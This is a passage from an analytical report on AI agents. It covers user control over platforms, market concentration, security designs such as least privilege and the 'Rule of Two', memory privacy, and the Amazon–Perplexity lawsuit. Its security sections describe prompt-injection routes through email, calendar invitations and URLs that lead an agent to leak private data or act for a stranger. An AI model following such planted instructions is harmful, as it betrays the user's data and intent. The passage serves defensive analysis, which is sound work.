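Volunteers ran many of the early defences against spam. They published lists of abusive senders, and a listed sender could dispute the listing in public. As spam became an industry, large providers such as Gmail and Outlook switched to filters trained on private data. Inboxes became much cleaner, but a small organisation whose mail goes missing often cannot find out why. The main industry group for anti-spam standards restricts its membership and does not publish its proceedings. Gamba and colleagues conclude that a service can improve for each user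 while users and small senders lose their say in how it works, though they do not claim that cleaner inboxes required this loss.

Users of recommender systems have never had much control, because the platforms have always owned the data and software and set the systems' goals. A browser extension can reorder a feed, but it cannot show users what the platform left out.

Ad blockers used EasyList, a public list of advertising addresses and page elements that volunteers maintained and anyone could copy and change. Blocking worked because browsers let extensions inspect and cancel a page's requests. In 2019 Google announced a redesign of Chrome's extension system that would limit the number and complexity of extensions' blocking rules. Google gave security and speed as its reasons and did not ban ad blockers, but Chrome can no longer run the volunteers' lists in full. Firefox kept the older design,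 so uBlock Origin, a blocker that takes no money to let advertisements through, still has all its functions there.

Users also kept some control in American investment advice, where the law requires advisers to act in their clients' interests. The public can comment on the Securities and Exchange Commission's rules and challenge them in court. In 2025, after industry opposition, the commission withdrew a proposal to extend conflict-of-interest rules to algorithms, but advisers' existing duty to their clients remained. Even so, some robo-advisors steer clients towards affiliated funds or pay below-market interest on uninvested cash. Audits of American and European services also found that some questions about a client's appetite for risk did not affect the result.

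Gamba and colleagues draw three conditions for lasting control from these cases. Outsiders must be able to observe enough to judge the software, users must have a place outside the platform's control to run alternatives, and people must have a formal way to challenge decisions. Firefox met the second condition for ad blocking, but only for people willing to switch browsers.

For agents, Gamba and colleagues look at the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connectors that Anthropic released in November 2024 and gave to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. Anyone can read the standard and propose changes, but a board of technology companies and other large firms, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, controls the foundation's budget and membership rules. User organisations have no formal place on the board. These firms have looser control over the standard than Google has over Chrome,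 because people can run their own software under it. But most people use an agent that a company hosts, and that company decides which services the agent may reach.

The four histories mostly concern the United States and Europe, and Gamba and colleagues accept that other explanations fit parts of them, such as better technology in the case of spam. The histories still weaken the assumption that an agent will stay loyal because users like it. Millions of people liked ad blockers, but Google could restrict the blockers because it owned the browser.

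### Many agents, two of them dominant

The number of competitors is the best evidence against the argument that one agent would become a gatekeeper. David Pawlan runs Assistant Bench, a website that compares how AI assistants handle the same everyday requests. By the end of September 2026, he had counted 122 assistants, 64 of them general-purpose ones for consumers, according to 鲍 in *“个人AI代理”凭什么收费？*. If one agent steers its users towards expensive products, its competitors have a reason to expose it and offer something better.

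But a count of products shows little about which ones people use. In HUMAN Security's October data, Meta and OpenAI sent 89% of all agent requests, and Muse alone sent 59%. Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, sent 3.6%. At the peak of Cyber Week, Muse accounted for roughly 70% of agents' retail activity in HUMAN Security's data (Prior, *Muse Powers 70% Of Agentic Cyber Week Traffic*, 2026). Forter, another company, found that Muse placed 53% of orders by AI agents (The Agile Brand Guide, *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News*, 2026).

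Each company can count only the traffic or orders it observes, so these figures are not market shares in the usual sense. *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* (Southern, 2026) limits its claim to the requests that one firm sees. An agent that opens twenty pages for a task also looks bigger in traffic counts than one that opens five. Still, two companies measuring different things both found that Muse accounted for more than half of what they measured.

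Meta's Muse reached the leading position within three months of its launch, so that position was open to a newcomer in 2026. But Azhar cites an estimate that more than 95% of Muse's early users already used Facebook, which gave Muse an audience no start-up could match. Its success is therefore better evidence that one large company can challenge another than that a small company can.

Cost is a serious obstacle for small companies. Anish Acharya, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z and an investor in Assistant Bench, estimates that running an ambitious agent costs about $20 per user per day, or around $600 a month. That is thirty times the price of a $20 monthly subscription. Commissions would not easily cover the cost either, since an 8% commission on a $200 purchase is $16, less than the cost of one day's use. Most people use their agents far less intensively, and Acharya expects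 costs to fall, but for now a free agent needs an owner that can afford losses. Of the 122 assistants, 65 charged at least some users and only 13 were entirely free.

Other advantages of size don't depend on price. Meta can negotiate with Walmart, while a five-person company may have to get its agent through websites that try to block it. Phone makers control access to their devices, a problem that the EU's Android decision addresses. An agent's memory of its user also makes it harder to switch to another. Large companies can buy their rivals too, so a market with 122 assistants one year can have far fewer the next. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* argues that Google, Meta and Microsoft became dominant because their data, computing infrastructure and money let them push out competitors or quickly acquire them.

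### Concentration in the models underneath

Even if many agents survive, they may all depend on a few model suppliers. Suppose sixty agents, each with a different owner, run on models from the same three companies. A user who suspects that one agent is steering them can switch to another, but the three suppliers can still raise everyone's costs or cut off an agent that competes with their own. Conversely, if one agent has most of the users and can switch among thirty models, its owner has power over shops, while the model suppliers have little power.

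Letting users take their memories and connections to another agent helps against a dominant agent but not a dominant supplier. Open-weight models help against a dominant supplier, but a small agent that uses them still lacks Meta's users and its agreements with retailers.

Rondina and colleagues attribute the concentration in the model market to the cost of building models, which favoured the largest internet companies. OpenAI and Anthropic also entered, but with heavy funding from some of those companies. OpenClaw's long list of model suppliers shows that agent makers have alternatives, at least for users who can accept a weaker model. However, Meta and OpenAI are strong in both models and agents, since each builds its own models and runs one of the two agents that HUMAN Security saw most often. A start-up that builds its assistant on OpenAI's models therefore pays a competitor for every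 task its users give it.

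## The case for keeping agents narrow

Unlike the gatekeeper argument, the case for narrow agents applies even when users run the agent themselves. A stranger's email can trick an agent that serves no commercial interest into giving away or misusing whatever it has access to. Researchers who make this case generally accept that broad agents are useful, but they object to how much one program can access at once.

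### Least privilege

The case for narrow agents starts with least privilege, the security rule that a program should get only the access its current task needs. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, credits Saltzer and Schroeder with stating it formally in 1975. Any program may fail or be taken over by an attacker, and restricting its access beforehand limits the damage. For example, a torch app with no access to a phone's contacts cannot leak them, even if the app is badly written.

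Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, explain why the rule of granting a program only the permissions it needs suits ordinary apps better than agents. An app does a fixed job, so its developer can choose the permissions before anyone installs it, and others can check them against the code. An agent's job depends on what the user requests, and the next request may need quite different permissions. Agents therefore tend to have the same access to all their tools for every task, whether or not the task needs them.

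An agent can have far more access than its task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. To summarise the open issues in one project, the assistant needs two read-only tools. One common type of access key gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can access.

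An agent with access to a powerful tool may use it even when a weaker one would do. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which six of eleven agents picked an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. The maker of a narrow assistant can avoid this by leaving the powerful tool out.

### Three dangerous ingredients

Some combinations of access are much worse than others. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three ingredients that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to text that a stranger could have written, and a way to communicate with the outside world. The hidden request for the traveller's passport needed all three, because the stranger's email supplied the instruction, the passport scan was the data to steal, and sending mail was the way to get it out. An agent that can't send mail but can load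 a web address can still pass on stolen data as part of that address.

Willison advises users to avoid the combination entirely, because models cannot reliably distinguish instructions by their source. A filter that catches 95% of attacks does not reassure him, since an attacker can keep trying. In August 2026, after none of 720 test attacks on Anthropic's coding agent succeeded, Willison (2026) still wanted a practical way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

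The three abilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent are usually spread across different tools. In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) examined 12,230 tools built for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. They confirmed that 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could reach private data and 190 could send data out, but only two could do all three. A user can install several tools that each look harmless and, without noticing, give an agent all three abilities.

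Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's idea into a design rule. An agent may have at most two of three properties in one session: it can process untrustworthy input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must not act on its own, and at the least a person or some other reliable check has to approve its actions. The third property is broader than Willison's, and he welcomes the change in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) because the trifecta covers only stolen data. An agent that deletes files or makes a payment on a stranger's instructions can do harm without leaking anything.

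Meta illustrates the rule with a hypothetical email assistant, which can drop any one of the properties. It can read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to sensitive data (for instance, in a test environment), or read everything but write only to trusted recipients unless the user has checked the draft. The first option would have kept the assistant from seeing the airline's cancellation notice unless the airline was on the trusted list, and the second is of little use to someone who wants help with an inbox.

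The agent that rebooked the flight had all three properties, and it entered the traveller's route and dates on several travel sites without asking for approval. Meta published the rule ten months before it launched Muse. The company describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that it can still fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

### A hundred routes

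Simple arithmetic shows how quickly the combinations multiply. Suppose a person uses six services:

| Service | Carries outsiders' text | Holds private data | Can send or pay |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Email | yes | yes | yes |
| Web | yes | no | yes |
| Calendar | yes | yes | yes |
| Shopping | yes | yes | yes |
| Bank | no | yes | yes |
| Health records | no | yes | no |

The calendar carries outsiders' text because anyone can send an invitation, and the shopping account because anyone can write a product review. (The example ignores the notes that people can attach to bank transfers.)

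An attack needs a place to plant text, some private data and an outward action. If one agent holds all six services, it can combine any of the four sources of text with any of the five stores of data and any of the five ways to act:

4 × 5 × 5 = 100 routes.

Text in a calendar invitation can lead an agent to open the user's health records and email them to a stranger.

If each service has its own assistant, and the assistants cannot communicate with one another, there are three routes in total, one each through the email, calendar and shopping assistants, which have all three ingredients. The web assistant has no private data, the bank's assistant doesn't read outsiders' text, and the health assistant neither reads outsiders' text nor has a way to send anything. If the user adds a messaging app with all three ingredients, the general agent's count rises to 5 × 6 × 6 = 180, while the separate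 assistants' total rises to four.

These figures count routes, so they do not mean that the general agent is 33 times as likely to leak something. The routes share steps, so one defense can close many of them. Twenty-five of the hundred begin in the calendar, and an agent that reliably ignored instructions in invitations would close all 25, but an attacker needs only one route that works.

The count also leaves out attacks that need no private data. Shortly after praising the Rule of Two, Willison objected that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even with nothing to steal. The web assistant in the example could still place a bogus order. The general agent has 4 × 5 = 20 of these direct routes from planted text to an action and the separate assistants have four, so narrow scope still helps, but by less than in the original count.

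The assistants also have to stay isolated from one another. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines how the permissions of several agents in a company can combine. If the calendar assistant may pass an invitation to the email assistant, the planted text goes with it, and some of the closed routes reopen.

### One stolen login

Breadth also makes an ordinary stolen password more serious. A thief who takes over a general agent's account can get into every linked service, not just the one a narrow assistant would expose, and can use the agent to search them all.

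Using six narrow assistants, one for each service, may mean protecting six accounts instead of one. Suppose a thief has a 1% chance of breaking into any one account in a year, and that break-ins are independent. The chance of at least one break-in is then about 5.9% with six assistants, compared with 1% with a single agent. But breaking into the single agent's account exposes all six services, while breaking into one assistant's account exposes only one, so the thief gets into 0.06 services a year on average in both cases.

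Separating agents replaces one rare disaster with smaller, more frequent losses, without necessarily reducing the average number of exposed services. Many people would accept that exchange, because a thief can do more with a person's mail, bank details and health records together than with each alone. Separation helps less when the stolen account is the email assistant's, since access to an inbox often lets a thief reset the passwords for everything else.

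### Information in the wrong place

A broad agent can harm its user's privacy without any attacker. People tell a doctor things they would not tell an employer, and they may not mind the doctor passing them on to a specialist. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum uses the term contextual integrity for the principle that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to AI memory. A user who mentions an illness while asking for health advice does not expect it to influence an email to a colleague, even if the user turned memory on.

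KC and colleagues give a more serious hypothetical example. A cancer survivor has a legal right not to tell an insurer about the diagnosis. The survivor tells a chatbot with memory about a fear that the cancer will return, and later asks it for help with an insurance questionnaire. The chatbot's draft never mentions cancer, but it refers to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. The survivor submits it, and the insurer's software rates the applicant as a higher risk. Every step is lawful, and nobody repeats the original conversation. European data protection law restricts the use of data for purposes incompatible with the original one, but KC and colleagues think this restriction covers only part of the problem.

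Harmless facts can also combine into a sensitive one. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 288 artificial cases to test this in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* In one, the user mentions an appointment date, then a booking code, and later comes across a directory showing that the code stands for a counselling programme at a certain clinic. The agent then gets an ordinary task, such as writing a packing list. Across six memory systems, a small open-weight model revealed the full secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, although it was instructed not to volunteer private facts. When given the complete conversations instead of selected memories, it revealed the secret in 22.9% of cases. With no history, it never revealed the secret, but it also declined all or part of the task about half the time.

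Better training may reduce such leaks. In a test reported in *It Takes Two* (2026), another small model handled a growing series of tasks for the same user. Its leakage rate reached about 26% after 48 tasks, but a new training method kept the rate below 5%. Rules about which memories an agent may retrieve also reduce leaks, but *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) reports that they make the agent's answers less helpful.

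But people often want information to move from one setting to another. In an example from New America's *AI agents and memory*, an agent books a doctor's appointment using the user's calendar, preferred transport and insurance details, each from a different app. Most patients would welcome this. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent may turn one instruction into actions in several settings at once, which makes it hard to list the right norms in advance. An assistant inside the navigation app avoids the problem because it never receives the insurance details. A chatbot with no connected accounts may still have the problem, since the cancer survivor's chatbot needed only its memory to cause it.

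### What narrow assistants cost

Copying details by hand from one narrow assistant to another takes time and can leak information. Someone in a hurry may paste a whole email into the hotel's chat when the booking number would do, and any text an attacker planted in the email goes with it.

Six narrow assistants can also come from six companies, each with its own privacy policy, storage and security staff. The user has to judge all of them, and the weakest may be much worse than a single large provider. A shop's assistant works for the shop, which brings back the conflict of interest that an agent acting for the user is meant to remove.

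An app with a narrow purpose can still have broad permissions. *OAuthHub* (2026) analyses 62 apps from Google's marketplace, including an add-on that connects Slack to Google Drive. The add-on needs to create files and change who can see them, but its permission lets it view, edit and delete every file the user has there. This is partly Google's fault, because its permission options are too coarse for many apps to request less access.

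Narrow assistants can also fail within their own scope. An email assistant has all three of Willison's ingredients from the start. In 2025, researchers showed that the assistants inside Salesforce and Notion could leak business data. Even an attack confined to one inbox can do a lot of harm if that inbox holds twenty years of letters, bills and test results.

### Permissions cut to each task

One compromise is to keep a single general agent but change its permissions with every task. When a traveller asks for a new flight, another program works out which permissions the task requires and grants them only until it is done. This program has to be separate from the agent, because an agent that has read a malicious email could otherwise grant itself more permissions.

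*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides such limits into several levels. The program can hide tools the task does not need and check whether each step requires the tool the agent has chosen. It can also restrict the details of an action, such as the recipient or the amount, and pass on only part of the data a tool returns. If the agent hands work to a second agent, the second should get no more access than its part of the job requires.

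For the cancelled flight, the agent might get permission to read the inbox and calendar, browse the web, buy one ticket for up to $400 and write to the hotel. It would have no access to the bank, the shopping account or the health records. That leaves three sources of text, two stores of private data and two ways to act, which reduces the number of routes from 100 to 3 × 2 × 2 = 12. The spending limit and the single permitted recipient would make many of those routes less useful to an attacker.

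Today's connectors make such precise limits difficult. Most rely on OAuth, a standard for giving one program access to another without sharing a password. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that OAuth permissions cover a kind of operation, such as starting a transfer, rather than the particular transfer the user asked for. The paper proposes permissions derived from the user's request, which the service could check before acting.

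Even a perfect permission system would sometimes find more than one right permission to grant. The Model Context Protocol recommends starting with minimal access and asking for more when necessary, but *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) shows that some tasks have no single smallest sufficient permission. To find the date of a dental appointment, for example, an agent could either read the calendar or search the inbox, and neither permission includes the other.

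Noyan measured how well software can predict the permissions a task needs, using requests from employees of an imaginary company. Limits based on each employee's department removed 27.9% of the access, weighted by risk, that an agent with every permission would have had. Adding a small model that read each request raised this to 84.4%, but the model also withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of the test tasks, more than twice the limit Noyan set beforehand. The 84.4% counts these wrongly withheld permissions as removed access, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. A larger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, withheld a necessary permission in 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42%. Each wrong refusal either stops the work or sends the user another approval request, and people who get many of these requests may stop reading them.

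Permissions limited to what each task needs also fit poorly with an agent that looks for work by itself. The dot that noticed an unsent invoice had no assigned task, so there was no request to base its permissions on. It could find the invoice only because it was free to look around.

Follow-up requests also cause trouble. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to comment on an entry in a project tracker and then to summarise it. Clearing the agent's working memory between the two requests is safe, but the agent loses what it has learned. If the agent keeps that memory, any planted text stays there while the agent's permissions change.

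Parkinson and colleagues propose a strict answer, which they have not yet tested. An agent could obtain extra access for a limited time by using part of a limited budget, and more powerful access would use more of it. The system would also record what the agent had read. Once the agent had read both untrusted text and private data, it could not gain a way to communicate externally in the same session, however much of its budget remained. Under that rule, the traveller's agent could read the cancellation email and the calendar, but it could not then open an airline's website. The traveller would have to start a new session and give it the route, the date and the free hours, much as with the narrow assistants.

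## Whether a website may shut out a user's agent

Even an agent with carefully limited permissions cannot help a shopper if the shop refuses to deal with it. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity to keep the agent in its Comet browser out of Amazon's store. The case produced the first federal appeals court ruling on whether agents acting for users may enter online platforms, according to Country News' *Amazon loses ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. The court ruled for Perplexity under American hacking law, but Amazon can still block agents by technical means and may yet win on other grounds.

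### The lawsuit and the injunction

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the Amazon store. Comet's agent, which Perplexity calls the Assistant, shopped there anyway. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, and went to court when neither kept the Assistant out.

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the federal act, Amazon has to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. Comet's users had allowed the Assistant into their Amazon accounts, but Amazon had not, so the dispute at first seemed to depend on whose permission counted.

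An earlier case favoured Amazon. Power Ventures ran a service that brought people's social media accounts together, and its users willingly gave it their Facebook passwords. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Facebook could still revoke Power's access, and that Power broke the law by continuing to use the site after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied this rule to AI agents before Amazon's case.

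District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while the case continues, on 9 March 2026. Chesney thought the question was close but found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Perplexity's Assistant, whatever its customers had allowed. The injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's store and told the company to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*.

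The ban never took effect. Chesney delayed it for seven days so that Perplexity could ask the Ninth Circuit for a longer pause. On 17 March, the day the ban was due to start, Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the appeals court had put the ban on hold until it decided the appeal.

### Why the court held that the user enters the store

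Suppose a Comet user asks the Assistant to find a kettle on Amazon. Comet runs on the user's computer. It requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it, as any browser would. The Assistant then takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction, such as to click a particular product. The Assistant clicks, the browser requests the next page from Amazon, and the cycle repeats.

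Throughout this process, Amazon's servers communicate only with the user's browser. Perplexity's servers choose the steps but never contact Amazon. The clearest description of this arrangement is in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the judges found this description consistent with both companies' accounts.

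On 4 August 2026 a three-judge panel vacated the injunction. Judge Milan Smith's opinion starts from the wording of the federal act, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that access means entering a computer system or a part of it. Perplexity's servers had not entered Amazon's. The Assistant could not be the one that entered either, because "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The user was therefore the one who entered, and the user has an account and may enter the store.

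The judges also reasoned that if Amazon were right, a user who let the Assistant into an account might be guilty of helping Perplexity break in, because the act is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits. They doubted that Congress had meant to expose shoppers to prosecution. Courts also resolve real ambiguities in criminal laws in the defendant's favour. California's law defines access more broadly, but it too applies to the person who gains access or causes it, so Amazon's claim under it failed for the same reason.

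The panel did not overturn the Power Ventures decision. As SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) explains, that decision mostly concerned authorisation, and the court largely assumed that access had occurred. Power's own systems had also caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine. In another case, a district court cleared a browser extension that only collected data Facebook had already sent to its users. The Assistant also clicks and buys, so neither case matched it exactly.

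The distinction is narrow, because Perplexity's servers direct the purchase and the user receives the kettle whether or not those servers contact Amazon themselves. The ruling may therefore protect some agents better than others. OpenClaw's Gateway runs on the user's device, much as Comet does, while a dot browses from the cloud, so a shop receives its requests from there. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* warns developers that agents carry more legal risk if they do not use the customer's computer as a relay.

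An agent's independence may also matter. The Assistant starts only when a user directs it, whereas some newer agents look for work by themselves. The law firm ZwillGen notes in its *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) that the judges declined to decide whether a developer with more control over its agent could be the one gaining access. They also did not rule on authorisation or the $5,000 loss.

### Later moves by Amazon

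Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. It argued that the panel had applied the wrong standard of review and that the ruling should not "occupy the field" where there is so little case law, according to Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August ruling stands, but it settles only whether Amazon should have received a preliminary injunction. The lawsuit went back to the district court.

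Amazon filed an amended complaint there on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relies on contract law. The accusation could matter a great deal because the August ruling depends on a description of which computers communicate with which.

Contract claims have succeeded where hacking claims failed. hiQ Labs collected data from public LinkedIn profiles, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that this was not access without authorisation. The district court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly by using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 damages judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

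Amazon may find it harder to bring a contract claim against Perplexity. According to IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, Amazon's conditions on agents apply to customers who use or allow one, not to the companies that make them. The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that Amazon remains free to regulate access through its terms for users. So the people most clearly in breach may be Amazon's own customers, whom it has little wish to sue. It could suspend their accounts instead, and the threat of losing their order history and stored payment details might stop many people from using an agent.

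Other claims remain possible. Wilson Sonsini mentions trespass to chattels, which is interference with someone else's property (here, Amazon's servers), and the federal ban on getting around digital locks. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's post, recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster defeated a company whose software helped brokers buy scarce tickets, and asks whether Amazon might similarly win against Perplexity under a different law.

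The August ruling found that Perplexity probably did not commit hacking, but it does not oblige Amazon to let agents in, and Amazon can keep trying to detect and stop them. On the evening of 20 September, Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse, after Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well.

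### What Amazon stands to lose

Amazon's most persuasive complaint is that companies conceal when an agent is using its site. Browsers normally send each website a user-agent string, which is text identifying the program making the request. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal when the Assistant was active. Amazon makes the same complaint about Muse. A shop that cannot tell an agent from a person cannot set separate rules for agents, and may find it harder to trace what went wrong with an order.

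Security is a related worry. Amazon says Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta stores passwords separately, which addresses part of that complaint, but a shop still has reason to be careful when software signs in to an account, because a thief with a stolen password may also use software to sign in. Prompt injection could also lead an agent to place an order its user didn't want.

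Agents also affect Amazon's advertising business. An advertiser that pays for clicks wants them to come from people who might be persuaded, so Amazon has to recognise agents to bill advertisers fairly. Better detection would solve this billing problem but would not replace the income Amazon loses when agents ignore sponsored listings.

Amazon also expects customers to blame it for an agent's mistakes. It argued that the Assistant might miss the best price or product, and it says agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages. The Ninth Circuit found this harm abstract, reasoning that users who choose the Assistant would hold the Assistant responsible. That is a fair answer on reputation, but if an agent orders the wrong kettle, Amazon may still have to pay for the return, even if the customer blames Perplexity.

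The judges also found Amazon's evidence of a cybersecurity risk limited. They were deciding on an early record, though, and Amazon may produce better evidence as the case continues.

Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. Using Comet to buy a kettle is more like sending a friend to the shop, and shops don't usually require people shopping for a friend to register. The comparison fits Muse better, because Meta plans to charge businesses for the sales Muse brings them.

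### What users stand to lose

Perplexity argues that the account belongs to a customer Amazon has already agreed to serve, and that the customer chose the browser. It compares the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which fills in an address and card number at checkout without asking the shop's permission. Amazon objects that ordinary browsers don't also find the product. The Ninth Circuit did not say whose comparison was better.

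Perplexity also says that Amazon wants to keep customers from avoiding the "pervasive advertising" it shows them, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. Perplexity's lawyers make the same point on the podcast Law, disrupted, and add that people who buy through the Assistant may avoid Amazon's attempts to sell them more. Perplexity has an obvious interest in this account, but income from advertising does give Amazon a reason to block even an agent that causes no security problems.

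Perplexity also made a broader argument about competition. In its opening brief, it warned that the injunction would let platforms use criminal laws against competing technology that their own users choose to install, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute supported Perplexity in a joint brief (2026). The Ninth Circuit agreed that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

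Goldman sees a problem with either rule. If websites can create legal barriers just by writing them into their terms, people may have to check dozens of contracts before doing ordinary things online. But Amazon had stated its wishes clearly, and website operators need legal means to keep out hostile visitors. Goldman expects them to claim more power than they need whenever the law allows it.

### Why agents have reason to hide

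Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid. A website can list a visitor by name in the file only if the visitor has given one. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) observes that Muse had not given a name for Amazon to list, so Amazon relied on its Conditions of Use instead.

Requiring every agent to identify itself would be simple, but Amazon has said that identification would allow it to block the Assistant. Developers would have more reason to identify their agents if doing so did not usually get them banned, since an unidentified agent may keep its access to a shop its customers favour. A label would not be enough in any case, because any program can send a false user-agent string. The shop would need some way to verify who is responsible for the agent, such as the credentials that Kapoor and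 colleagues propose.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* offers three principles for such dealings: delegation, transparency and proportional restriction. Applied to Amazon, delegation would let customers send an agent to do what they are allowed to do themselves. Transparency would require the agent to identify itself. Proportional restriction would let Amazon limit agents, but only as much as a genuine problem required. If agents overloaded its servers, Amazon could cap how many pages they open per minute. If they placed too many mistaken orders, it could ask the customer to confirm each payment. A complete ban would need a much stronger reason.

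The principles work best together, because an agent has little reason to disclose that it is an agent if the shop can ban it for being one, and a shop would struggle to choose a proportionate restriction for visitors it cannot recognise. Someone would still have to decide what is proportionate. Amazon would probably call a ban on Muse a reasonable security measure, Meta would call it an attack on a competitor, and a court might take years to decide who is right. In the dispute with Perplexity, nine months passed before the appeals court ruled on even the early injunction.

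### What access does to investment

Even a harmless agent can reduce the income that pays for a website. *Delegation Rights* considers the economics of letting users send agents to platforms, including the effect on a platform's incentive to invest. An invented example shows why access for agents could strengthen or weaken that incentive.

A shop earns $5 from each sale, plus $3 from advertising if the customer browses the site in person. It is thinking of spending $6.5 million a year on detailed product guides, which it expects to bring in a million extra orders.

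| How the extra orders arrive | Extra orders | Average income per order | Gain or loss after costs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyone browses in person | 1 million | $8.00 | $1.5 million |
| Half come through agents | 1 million | $6.50 | $0 |
| All come through agents | 1 million | $5.00 | –$1.5 million |
| All come through agents, which pay $2 an order | 1 million | $7.00 | $0.5 million |
| All come through agents, which bring 40% more orders | 1.4 million | $5.00 | $0.5 million |

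If the shop can ban agents without losing customers, it writes the guides. If it has to admit them for free, the guides lose money once agents place more than half of the extra orders. The shop loses more if agents read the guides but buy the product elsewhere, because it doesn't even earn its $5.

A fee can restore the shop's incentive to invest. With a $2 fee, the shop invests and agents still have access, but a shop that is free to charge $50 an order could effectively shut them out. A right of access that allows fees therefore needs some limit on them, and whoever sets the limit has to know roughly what the shop's investment costs.

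Access can also encourage investment, as the last row shows. An agent that compares many shops may notice fast delivery or accurate descriptions that a hurried person would miss, and send more orders to the shop that provides them. Websites would have less reason to spend money on pages that keep people scrolling past advertisements, but customers might not mind. A veto discourages investment in agents, since few people will pay for a shopping agent that the largest shops block.

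### Evidence that would favour access or a veto

The case for a veto would be much stronger if identified agents caused more fraud, mistaken orders or disputed payments than people do. Retailers that accept Muse could check this by comparing its orders with those that customers place themselves, for similar products and customers, because people may be more willing to let an agent buy a kettle than a sofa. A higher rate of harm would still not justify a ban if a spending limit or an extra confirmation reduced it.

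It would also help to know whether Amazon would accept an agent that identifies itself, keeps passwords from the model and lets Amazon exclude its visits when billing advertisers. Such an agent would meet Amazon's stated objections, so if Amazon still refused it, lost advertising would be the likelier reason for the ban. That reason may deserve some weight, but Amazon would then need to show that agents' access reduces investment that customers value, and that a reasonable fee could not make up the difference.

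Researchers could compare what shops spend on descriptions, reviews and delivery after admitting agents with what shops that don't admit them spend. The comparison would be difficult to interpret because shops that expect to gain from agents are more likely to admit them, and might have invested more anyway. A legal change that forced similar shops to admit agents at different times would give clearer evidence of how admitting agents affects investment.

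Finally, the answer depends on how easily the user can switch to another service. A small shop that bans agents mostly harms itself, because customers can buy the same goods elsewhere. It is much harder to replace a bank that holds someone's mortgage, or a social network that holds years of messages from friends. A right of access is therefore easier to justify for a user's own accounts and records at such services than for every page of every shop.

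## Whether phone makers must give rival agents equal access

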